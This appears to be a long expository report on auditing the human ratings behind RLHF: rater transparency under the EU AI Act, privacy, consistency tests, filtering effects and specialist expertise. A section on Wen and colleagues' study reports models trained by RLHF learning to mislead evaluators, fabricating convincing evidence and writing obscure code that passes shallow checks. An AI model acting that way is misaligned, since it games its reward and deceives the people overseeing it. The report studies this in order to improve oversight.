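The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models, and developers must use an official form to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Human ratings belong in a section for other sources, which includes "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider". That section consists of a yes/no box, a space for a description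 and an optional comment.

Another part of the form has a space for regional or demographic features of the training data as a whole, where that information is relevant and readily available. The form has no field for the number, location, qualifications or pay of raters. Developers also don't have to reveal the exact mix of their sources, so a reader can't work out how much of the training relied on human ratings.

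The obligation began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the EU's AI Office began to enforce it a year later. The office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An exhaustive search for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has since counted 80 in its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, with 46 models still lacking one. The lab gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These grades measure how well a company completed the official form, so a high grade wouldn't necessarily mean that the summary describes the raters.

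### Who can check what

The developer's own staff can check the most. They can match each rating to the training run that used it, examine the ratings that colleagues removed and order new ratings to test a suspicion. But if a vendor employs the raters, the staff may see only account numbers, and would then need the vendor's help to confirm a rater's degree or find out whether two people share an account.

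A contracted auditor can work from a pseudonymous copy of the record, recalculate the concentration and trace a sample of ratings back to the vendor's employment and payment files. The sample can be small. If 5% of the ratings are recorded under the wrong rater, tracing 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling can't reveal ratings that the developer withheld, so the auditor should also compare the number of ratings in the record with the number the developer paid for and the number in the training files.

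Outsiders can read the public documents, analyse public datasets and test how a released model behaves. If the model is unusually cautious, they can't tell whether the raters, the instructions or something else made it so. Unlike other outsiders, the AI Office can verify that a company has filled in the form correctly and demand changes. But the form doesn't require a description of the raters, so this doesn't give the public one.

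### Protecting the raters

A record detailed enough for an audit can make individual raters identifiable. Haber and colleagues (2023) hired 14 people to label online attacks in Indonesian and Malay comments, and reported the group's ages, genders and ethnicities. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce that passage as an example of thorough reporting, but several of the ethnicities in it have only one member. If a dataset showed ethnicity beside each label, a colleague who knew the only Javanese rater could look up every comment that person had labeled an attack.

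Raters in larger pools can also be identified once a record combines several details. Six age bands, three genders, twenty countries and four levels of education make 1,440 combinations, which is more than the number of people in a pool of 1,000. Working hours can also identify people, even without their names. And a manager who can see raters' backgrounds could use that information to decide who gets work.

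The safest approach is to collect only the details about raters that a planned test needs, in broad categories, and to let raters decline to answer without losing work or pay. The developer can store this background data separately from the ratings and give the key that links them to someone who neither assigns work nor trains models. An auditor can then request results for groups without seeing individual records. The person holding the key should refuse to report on groups below a minimum size, such as ten raters, and set a date for deleting the data.

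A minimum group size doesn't keep individual raters' choices private if the auditor can compare overlapping groups. Suppose ten raters pick the cautious answer 62% of the time on average, and adding an eleventh raises the average to 64%. The eleventh must have picked it 84% of the time (11 × 64 − 10 × 62). Whoever holds the key therefore has to check each request against earlier ones.

These protections make the audit less precise. A minimum group size of ten hides a group of four, which may be the group whose views the pool lacks. The auditor can still report that the group is too small to test, and the developer can recruit more of its members. Voluntary answers also leave gaps. If 70 of 100 raters state their education and half of those have a degree, the share with a degree in the pool could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues nevertheless warn against pressing researchers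 to collect sensitive data where it is unnecessary or unsafe.

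## Testing whether ratings are stable judgements

Once the record shows who rated what, an auditor can compare groups of raters, such as doctors and laypeople, but should first check whether individual raters give the same answer when they see the same comparison twice. Suppose two groups both favour the cautious answer 80% of the time when they read carefully, but the second group chooses at random in 40% of comparisons. The second group then picks the cautious answer only 68% of the time. Random choices cause the entire 12-point gap, which an auditor could mistake for a difference in values.

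Disagreement between raters can reflect unstable judgements as well as different tastes. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each rater would also have matched their own earlier choice only 73% of the time, 40 raters with identical tastes could have produced the same figure. Separating the two explanations requires asking the same person the same question again.

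### Agreement and consistency

The usual measure of agreement between raters is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For simple labels, $D_o$ is the share of pairs of ratings on the same item that differ, and $D_e$ is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items. On a numerical scale, larger differences count for more. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

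Suppose two raters label ten answers as harmful or harmless and disagree on two of them. If they agree that four are harmful and four are harmless, shuffled labels would differ 52.6% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62. If they instead agree that all eight are harmless, shuffled labels would differ only 18.9% of the time, and alpha is −0.06. The raters agree on 80% of answers in both cases, but in the second they never agree that an answer is harmful.

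Alpha varies widely in practice. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 text-labelling studies. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven.

Checking whether a rater is self-consistent requires a different test, the hidden repeat, in which the rater sees the same item again without being told. The simplest score is the share of repeats that get the same answer as before.

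Raters can be consistent and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people judged on a five-point scale how similar two chatbot answers were in meaning. Agreement between raters was low, with an alpha of 0.33. But on 24 hidden repeats, with the two answers swapped, raters gave the same score 19 times and never moved by more than one point. The gap between these results is smaller than it looks, because different raters were also within a point of each other 81.5% of the time. Raters may also have remembered their scores, since some repeats came as few as 12 items after the original.

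Raters can also agree with each other while contradicting their own earlier choices. If every rater picks whichever answer appears first, and all of them see the same order, they agree perfectly, but reversing the order on a repeat flips every choice. Random wavering can't produce this pattern, because it lowers agreement along with consistency. An auditor who finds high agreement and low consistency should look for something that all the raters shared and that changed between the two showings, such as the order of the answers or the instructions.

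A pool's average rating can also be stable even when its members' individual ratings are not. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants re-rated 30 items, and their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original averages. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, reports a reliability of about 0.97 between random halves of its preference data. Figures this high leave little room for random error, but the raters could still share a bias.

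### How often raters contradict themselves

The most detailed evidence on whether ratings are stable judgements comes from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that many ratings don't record a preference at all, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings.

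They reanalysed two public datasets that link ratings to individual raters. In the first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots on topics of their choice and scored the answers. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's paired scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

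Both counts include differences that a careful rater might well make. In PRISM, only the prompts had to be similar, and an appendix shows that just 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the rest, the rater may have liked one answer better. Another appendix reports a rate of 55% for a much wider set of PRISM pairs, so the dataset doesn't yield one dependable figure.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations differed in the direction the researchers expected. The three pairs they judged equivalent give a better estimate of inconsistency. On these, raters' two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

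Two of the equivalent pairs show why it matters whether raters change their scores in the same direction. One pair asked in different words how to reverse-engineer an app. Although 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, the average barely moved, from 48.2 to 49.3. The other pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the two versions 100 and 0, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding raters would not remove that 15-point shift, because the change in wording led many of them to give lower scores. However, the raters may have seen a real difference between the prompts rather than made an error, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

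### Four explanations for a changed score

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which a rater had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these into four types:

| Type | What happened | Example | Pairs | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real preference | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or count for less |
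| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask a better question |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the answer or the task | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater had a real view that was still forming | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

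The types are useful because they need different fixes, but the percentages mean little. There are only 44 pairs, and the greeting alone would account for three of them, since three scores make three pairs. The researchers also selected pairs whose scores differed, so the sample can't show how often raters change their minds. They assigned the types by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which is largely why they classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes.

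The way PRISM collected its scores is another possible explanation. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants scored up to four answers together on a slider that hid the numbers, then two more answers from their favourite model at each later turn. A rater might reasonably give the same greeting 100 beside a rude answer and 50 beside a better one. If a model produced the same text twice in one turn, a rater could have seen both copies on one screen. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report when the ratings were made, so some of the 44 pairs may not show a change over time.

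### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency lowers harm ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If that is right, inconsistent raters make a dataset more permissive as well as noisier.

However, "consistent" here means giving similar scores to different prompts on the same theme, not giving the same score to a repeated prompt. The researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from random sets of that rater's scores. A lower ratio counts as more consistent. But Li and colleagues had written the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who separates mild prompts from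 severe ones can look less consistent than one who scores every prompt about children at 95.

The scale's upper limit can also give equally reliable raters different ratios. Imagine two raters who would repeat every score exactly. They score five prompts about harming children and five milder ones that belong to no harm theme. The lenient rater gives the child-harm prompts 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the others 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The strict rater scores each prompt 40 points higher than the lenient rater does, up to the maximum of 100, so four of the five child-harm prompts get 100. The variance of the child-harm scores divided by the variance of all ten scores is 0.38 for the lenient rater and 0.06 for the strict one.

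Dividing by each rater's variance corrects for people who spread their scores widely on everything, but it doesn't remove this ceiling effect. The paper's appendices include no test for it. Some of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from the scale itself, and measuring how much would require hidden repeats.

The appendices also support smaller effects than the abstract claims. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by over 13 points and flips 18.6% of majority harm verdicts. But 13.2 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the pool, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6. To test verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Panels from the more consistent half reached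 a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages.

Nor did the researchers retrain a reward model. They call it an open question whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would improve one.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether traits including age, education, income, politics and psychological profile predicted raters' inconsistency ratios, and found at most small effects. A developer therefore can't screen out inconsistent raters by demographic group. Li and colleagues found that ten of 13 traits helped to predict the harm scores themselves, with more educated raters giving lower scores, but the traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation.

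### The same question three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a cleaner test. People compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

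Participants who had first called an answer "much better" stayed with it in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". That is the expected pattern, but a gap this size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

Ratings with a 68% repeat rate can still be useful, because they can reflect real preferences mixed with a good deal of random error, which averaging can reduce. For example, if raters pick the answer they prefer 80% of the time, they will make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of comparisons. The test also counted a move to "about the same" as a change, so outright reversals were probably rarer than 32%. Paid raters may be less consistent, though, since they usually judge answers to strangers' questions.

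### When raters read "helpful" differently

Hidden repeats can't detect a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. In the antidepressant example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another reassuring and a third easy to act on, and each could make the same choice every time. AI raters can be consistent in the same way. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced its own scores for research papers more closely than human raters reproduced theirs, but notes that this doesn't make its scores more accurate.

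Some developers have let raters decide what such words mean. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about helpfulness and harm. Sometimes more than one reading is correct. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if "Malaysia" refers to the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it refers to the country formed when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined.

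Buyl and colleagues developed a way to infer which considerations raters put first. They had GPT-4o decide which of two answers each of 21 written principles favoured. When two principles conflicted, they counted which one matched the raters' choice. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs in two publicly available safety datasets. The researchers analysed each dataset as a whole, but an auditor who knew which rater made each choice could do the same for each person. The results depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles, which were not the instructions given to the raters.

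Differential item functioning analysis, a technique from psychological testing, identifies items that otherwise similar people answer differently depending on their group. The auditor first matches raters from two groups who judged a set of ordinary comparisons alike, then checks whether they diverge on a particular item. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of the other prefer a warm but vague answer to a dry, complete one. With 100 matched raters in each group, the margin of error on this 30-point gap is about 13 points, so the groups probably do judge the item differently. With ten in each, the margin is about 42 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

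A clear gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgements. The auditor can then split the question of which answer is more helpful into two, asking which is more informative and which is more reassuring. If the groups now agree on both, they had interpreted "helpful" differently, and the developer should rewrite the instructions. If they still disagree about which answer a chatbot ought to give, their values differ.

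### How to run hidden repeats

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per rater. On a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% costs $250.

That is enough to describe a pool but not to judge most individuals. If raters give the same answer again 80% of the time, 500 repeats across the pool estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if raters differ a lot. Twenty repeats for one person leave a margin of about 18 points. If a developer flags everyone who matches on 12 or fewer of 20, about 32 of every 1,000 raters with a true rate of 80% will be flagged by chance. Narrowing the margin for one person to 10 points takes about 62 repeats.

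Raters may remember their first answer if an item is repeated too soon. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 items between the original and the repeat, and using a different session where possible. For research, they suggest repeating 20–30% of items after one or two weeks. After a long gap, though, the instructions or the rater's opinion may have changed. Repeats should also fall at about the same point in a shift as the originals, so that inconsistency caused by fatigue isn't mistaken for a lack of opinion.

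The auditor should reverse the order of the answers in half the repeats. If raters' repeated choices match their first ones 85% of the time in the original order and 65% in the reversed order, position probably decided about 20% of the choices.

What to do with an unstable item depends on why it is unstable:

- **Position decides the choice.** Randomise the order and collect new ratings.
- **The criteria are unclear.** Rewrite them and have raters judge the item again.
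- **There is nothing to prefer**, as with most greetings. Leave the item out of the preference data.
- **Both answers are about equally good.** Keep the item and record both choices, which tells the reward model that the gap is small.

Close calls may be common. Chua and colleagues' participants accepted more than one of the three answers in 70% of their judgements. A rater who has to choose between two acceptable answers can choose differently the second time without having changed their mind, so the form should offer "about the same" and "can't judge".

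### How filtering changes the values in the data

Deleting every unstable judgement exaggerates whatever preference remains. Suppose raters pick the more confident of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. If they judge each comparison twice and their choices are independent, they pick the confident answer both times in 36% of comparisons and the other answer both times in 16%. If a developer keeps only these repeated choices, the confident answer wins 69% of the remaining comparisons. The reward gap doubles from 0.41 to 0.81, although no rater's preference has changed.

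Removing inconsistent raters can do more damage, because people with mild preferences repeat their choices less reliably than people with strong ones. Suppose 60 raters pick the cautious answer 90% of the time, and 40 others pick the forthcoming one 65% of the time. Together they choose the cautious answer in 68% of comparisons. On hidden repeats, the first group matches its earlier choices 82% of the time and the second 54.5%. With enough repeats, removing raters who match less than 60% of the time eliminates the entire second group, and the remaining raters choose the cautious answer in 90% of comparisons.

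Researchers make such cuts for ordinary reasons. After the three-day repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgements for its reward model, 291 of the 673 in which participants had preferred one answer. Chua and colleagues selected 44 people to cover Malaysia's ethnic groups and a range of ages, but had 20 left after quality checks and matching records, with only one person in some age bands.

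Filtering out raters who often disagree with the majority is riskier still, because they may disagree for reasons other than carelessness. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied a dataset in which three people labelled each online post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. When two raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the average overlap between the words they highlighted was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for raters who chose the same label (0.57). They seem to have relied on the same evidence but drawn the line between the two labels in different places, although with three raters per post the researchers couldn't rule out some random error.

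One way to screen for careless raters without treating disagreement as carelessness is to show them two identical answers and ask how similar they are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters gave the top score in 46 of 48 such checks. The developer should set the pass mark before looking at anyone's preferences, then compare how often the kept and removed raters chose the cautious answer. If the two groups differ, the filter has changed the values in the data, and the developer should report the results with and without it.

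## Testing whether raters can judge specialist answers

A rater can pass every hidden repeat without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone who knows no pharmacology but always picks the more confident answer about warfarin and ibuprofen will look perfectly consistent. To test whether raters can judge such questions, an auditor must know the correct answer and check whether raters still choose it when the wrong answer is better written.

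### The Scale AI and GlobalLogic cases

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a 2025 Inc. story about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme in which authorities in various fields were supposed to produce training data for Google. According to internal documents, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and AI-generated reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager who reviewed the work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. A Scale spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

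If the former manager is right, people without the required degrees did specialist work on Google's projects, but this doesn't show that Google trained a model on their work. Inc., quoted in the blog post *AI Management* (2025), writes only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers muddied Google's data. The published accounts don't show how much bad work got past Scale's checks, or how much of it was preference data rather than text the contributors wrote themselves.

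Scale's reply also addresses only part of the complaint. A spam filter can catch gibberish, but it may miss tidy, plausible work by a conscientious person without a medical degree. Such work can lead a reward model to favour style, as in the earlier example of raters who can't check the facts.

GlobalLogic is an outsourcing company whose contractors rate answers from Google's Gemini. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the contractors' instructions, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives both versions. Under the old version, contractors were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the new one, they could not skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, but had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force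 contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

Google replied that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems are working, and that raters also judge style and format. If so, the ratings are used to evaluate Gemini rather than train it, though they could still affect it indirectly through decisions about what to fix or release. The case shows that a large developer asked people to rate answers they couldn't fully check, but not that any model learned from the results.

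### What raters reward when they can't check

Suppose a rater sees two answers to the warfarin question. One says in two sentences that ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding and that the user should ask a pharmacist about alternatives. The other has headings, a table of doses and a confident conclusion that an occasional tablet is fine. A rater who doesn't know that the two drugs interact can judge only by appearance, and the second answer looks more thorough.

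Visible qualities can be evidence of a good answer. A longer answer may cover more of the question, and clear formatting may reflect clear thinking. But a model can learn to produce these qualities without the substance. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or flattering. In another study they cite, researchers trained a model against upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and its answers became longer but worse.

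People may find an adviser persuasive even when they notice its mistakes. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to a human or AI adviser that sometimes argued for wrong answers, then rated it on scales from 1 to 7. They rated the two kinds of adviser as incorrect equally often (4.0 for both) but found the AI more persuasive (5.3 against 4.4). Paid raters comparing two written answers might react differently from participants judging an adviser after a conversation.

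Laypeople sometimes prefer an expert's answer to an AI's. Participants in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. They also thought AI advice was more likely to mislead someone with little financial knowledge. But they found the expert advice easier to read, by 0.47 standard deviations, so its advantage could have come from its content, its style or both. Separating the two requires comparisons in which the better advice is harder to read.

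### How training can make answers harder to judge

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. They used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people who judged such arguments without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests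 for each problem. This substitute's correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

The researchers then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who could program in Python. These evaluators had three minutes to judge an argument, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

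| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators approved them more often. For one of the question-answering models, evaluators chose between two options and were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers limited the last column to questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the comparison would be fair.

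Reduced effort doesn't seem to explain the errors, since evaluators used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The problem was also widespread. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors on the trained model's answers. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, it got more answers right and its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

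The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on three to five tests they wrote themselves, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

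The models were small by current standards. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare evaluators of different skill, so their experiment doesn't show whether specialists, or the same people with more time, would also have been misled. It does show that raters' accuracy depends on the model they are judging. Raters who can judge today's answers may misjudge answers from a model trained to please them, so the auditor should repeat the test with answers from the newest version.

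### Crossing correctness with polish

In expert re-rating, qualified specialists judge a sample of comparisons again without seeing the first ratings. This alone shows how often lay raters pick the correct answer. To find out why they pick it, the auditor also needs to know which answer in each pair is more polished and to have enough pairs in which the correct answer is the less polished one.

Such pairs may be rare in existing data, but the auditor can make them. An editor takes a correct and an incorrect answer and writes a plain and a polished version of each. A specialist then confirms that the editing hasn't changed the content, because removing a single caveat can make a correct medical answer wrong. Each lay rater compares either the correct polished answer with the incorrect plain one or the correct plain answer with the incorrect polished one, but not both, since the first pair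 could give away the second.

Suppose lay raters pick the correct answer 88% of the time when it is the more polished one and 46% of the time when it isn't. Let *c* be the weight they give to correctness and *s* the weight they give to polish, both on the log-odds scale that reward models use. The two weights add up in the first kind of pair and oppose each other in the second:

$$c+s=\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12}=1.99 \qquad c-s=\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54}=-0.16$$

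Solving these gives 0.92 for correctness and 1.08 for polish. The table compares these raters with specialists and a second lay pool that ignores polish.

| Raters | Correct answer chosen when more polished | Correct answer chosen when plainer | Average | Weight of correctness | Weight of polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay pool A | 88% | 46% | 67% | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Lay pool B | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.71 | 0 |
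| Specialists | 95% | 85% | 90% | 2.34 | 0.60 |

The two lay pools have the same average, so a check that reported only accuracy would not distinguish them. A reward model trained on pool A would score a polished wrong answer 0.16 above a plain correct one, and training with a light penalty would widen the gap. A reward model trained on pool B would score the correct answer higher. The specialists also favor polish, but not enough to outweigh an error.

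The calculation assumes that the weights for correctness and polish add together. The auditor can test this with pairs of answers that differ only in correctness or only in polish. If the assumption holds, pool A should pick the correct answer about 71% of the time when both are equally polished, and the polished answer about 75% of the time when both are correct. If the measured rates are far from these, polish may matter more on hard questions than on easy ones, and the auditor should report each kind of pair separately.

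### How large a sample

The 46% figure matters most because it shows whether polish outweighs correctness. With 200 independent comparisons, its margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the true share could be above half. Narrowing the margin to 4 points would take about 600 comparisons.

A random sample of the preference data is unlikely to contain that many specialist questions. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that about 5.5% of the preference data from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is labeled "expert", meaning the question is sophisticated and belongs to a particular field. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons chosen at random would include about 55 expert ones. The auditor should instead draw a set number of comparisons from each subject, then weight the subjects by their share of the data when estimating an overall rate.

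If two specialists each spend ten minutes on each of 600 comparisons, the work takes 200 hours in total. At $111 an hour, the average pay Mercor reports for its platform, the work costs $22,200 before fees. That is a lot to spend on one subject but little compared with the cost of re-rating a whole dataset.

A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology examined how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, an evaluation based on the majority verdict works best with many items and a few raters for each. Measuring the range of opinion calls for fewer items, generally with more than ten raters each. An auditor could therefore use two or three specialists per item for drug interactions, but ten or more for a question like how much a chatbot should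 tell a patient who wants to stop her medication.

Lay raters and specialists should also judge under the same conditions at least once. If specialists have references and unlimited time while lay raters have two minutes, the gap between their judgments reflects those conditions as well as their knowledge.

An auditor could start more cheaply with existing datasets. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, which has 5,323 prompts and 227 crowdworkers. Each comparison has four ratings from workers of different expertise, so an auditor could check whether the more expert workers choose differently on the same answers. A difference wouldn't show which group was right, so the auditor would still need a sample with known answers.

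### When the specialists are wrong

Specialists' labeling errors make lay raters look more easily swayed by style than they are. Suppose the specialists mislabel a random 10% of the pairs in the example. Pool A then appears to pick the correct answer 84.6% of the time when that answer is polished and 42.6% when it is plain. The estimated weight of correctness falls from 0.92 to 0.70, while the weight of polish falls only from 1.08 to 1.00. Two specialists should therefore label each pair independently, and a third should review any pairs they disagree on.

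Specialists may hardly agree on questions with no known answer. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

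Baig and colleagues report that agreement among judgements made with strong confidence rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. This rise could be due to chance, because there were only 76 such comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Across all judgements, agreement was 49% after discussion, which suggests that discussion alone did little.

For the final test of 92 pairs, the researchers kept only strongly confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Agreement on ordinary proposals is probably much lower, because the filters removed most of the close comparisons. An auditor who discards every comparison on which specialists disagree also removes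 hard cases, and should describe the result as accuracy on clear cases.

A language model classified the reasons for disagreement from transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time and better references could fix both problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. Only new evidence could settle those disagreements. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. This is a disagreement about values, which more expertise wouldn't necessarily resolve.

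The rate at which specialists agree with each other is also a misleading benchmark for anyone else's accuracy. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that AI judges matched the majority of human raters more often than the humans matched each other. It cautions that this comparison is uneven, because a majority vote has less random error than one person's judgement. Suppose three specialists and an AI judge are each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. Any two specialists agree 68% of the time, but the AI judge agrees with the majority of the three 74% of the time, even though it is no more accurate. A fairer test takes each specialist in turn and compares how often that specialist and the AI judge agree with the same panel of other specialists.

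### Credentials and skill

A degree or a licence doesn't show that someone can judge a particular question. Some of the researchers in TASTE judged proposals outside their own areas. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) used three general practitioners, each with four or five years' experience, to compare answers to medical questions about images. It reports that at least two of the three agreed every time, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two answers.

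A short test with known answers measures skill better. If raters must judge at least 15 of 20 pairs correctly, about 2% of those who guess will pass, and about 1% of those who are right 90% of the time will fail. The wrong answer should be the more polished one in half the pairs, so that raters can't pass by always picking the polished answer.

Specialists are also a narrow pool with shared habits. The ten researchers in TASTE came from two organisations, and Baig and colleagues warn that their views may not represent those of other safety researchers. In the antidepressant example, doctors may share a professional caution that many patients don't. If the auditor treats the doctors' preferred answer as correct, a layperson who values the patient's independence will seem mistaken. Specialists should therefore judge whether each answer describes withdrawal accurately, and a broader group should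 judge how much a chatbot should tell her.

### Finding raters who know the subject

If a test shows that raters can't judge a subject, its questions can be sent to people who can, but finding those people is hard for a company with a large, changing workforce. In a job advertisement titled *Product Manager, Contributor Quality and Enablement*, Scale AI calls identifying the right contributors for a project its "biggest business problem". In another, *Product Manager, Trust & Safety*, it mentions more than 500,000 contributors in over 100 countries and describes its current approach to fraud as reactive.

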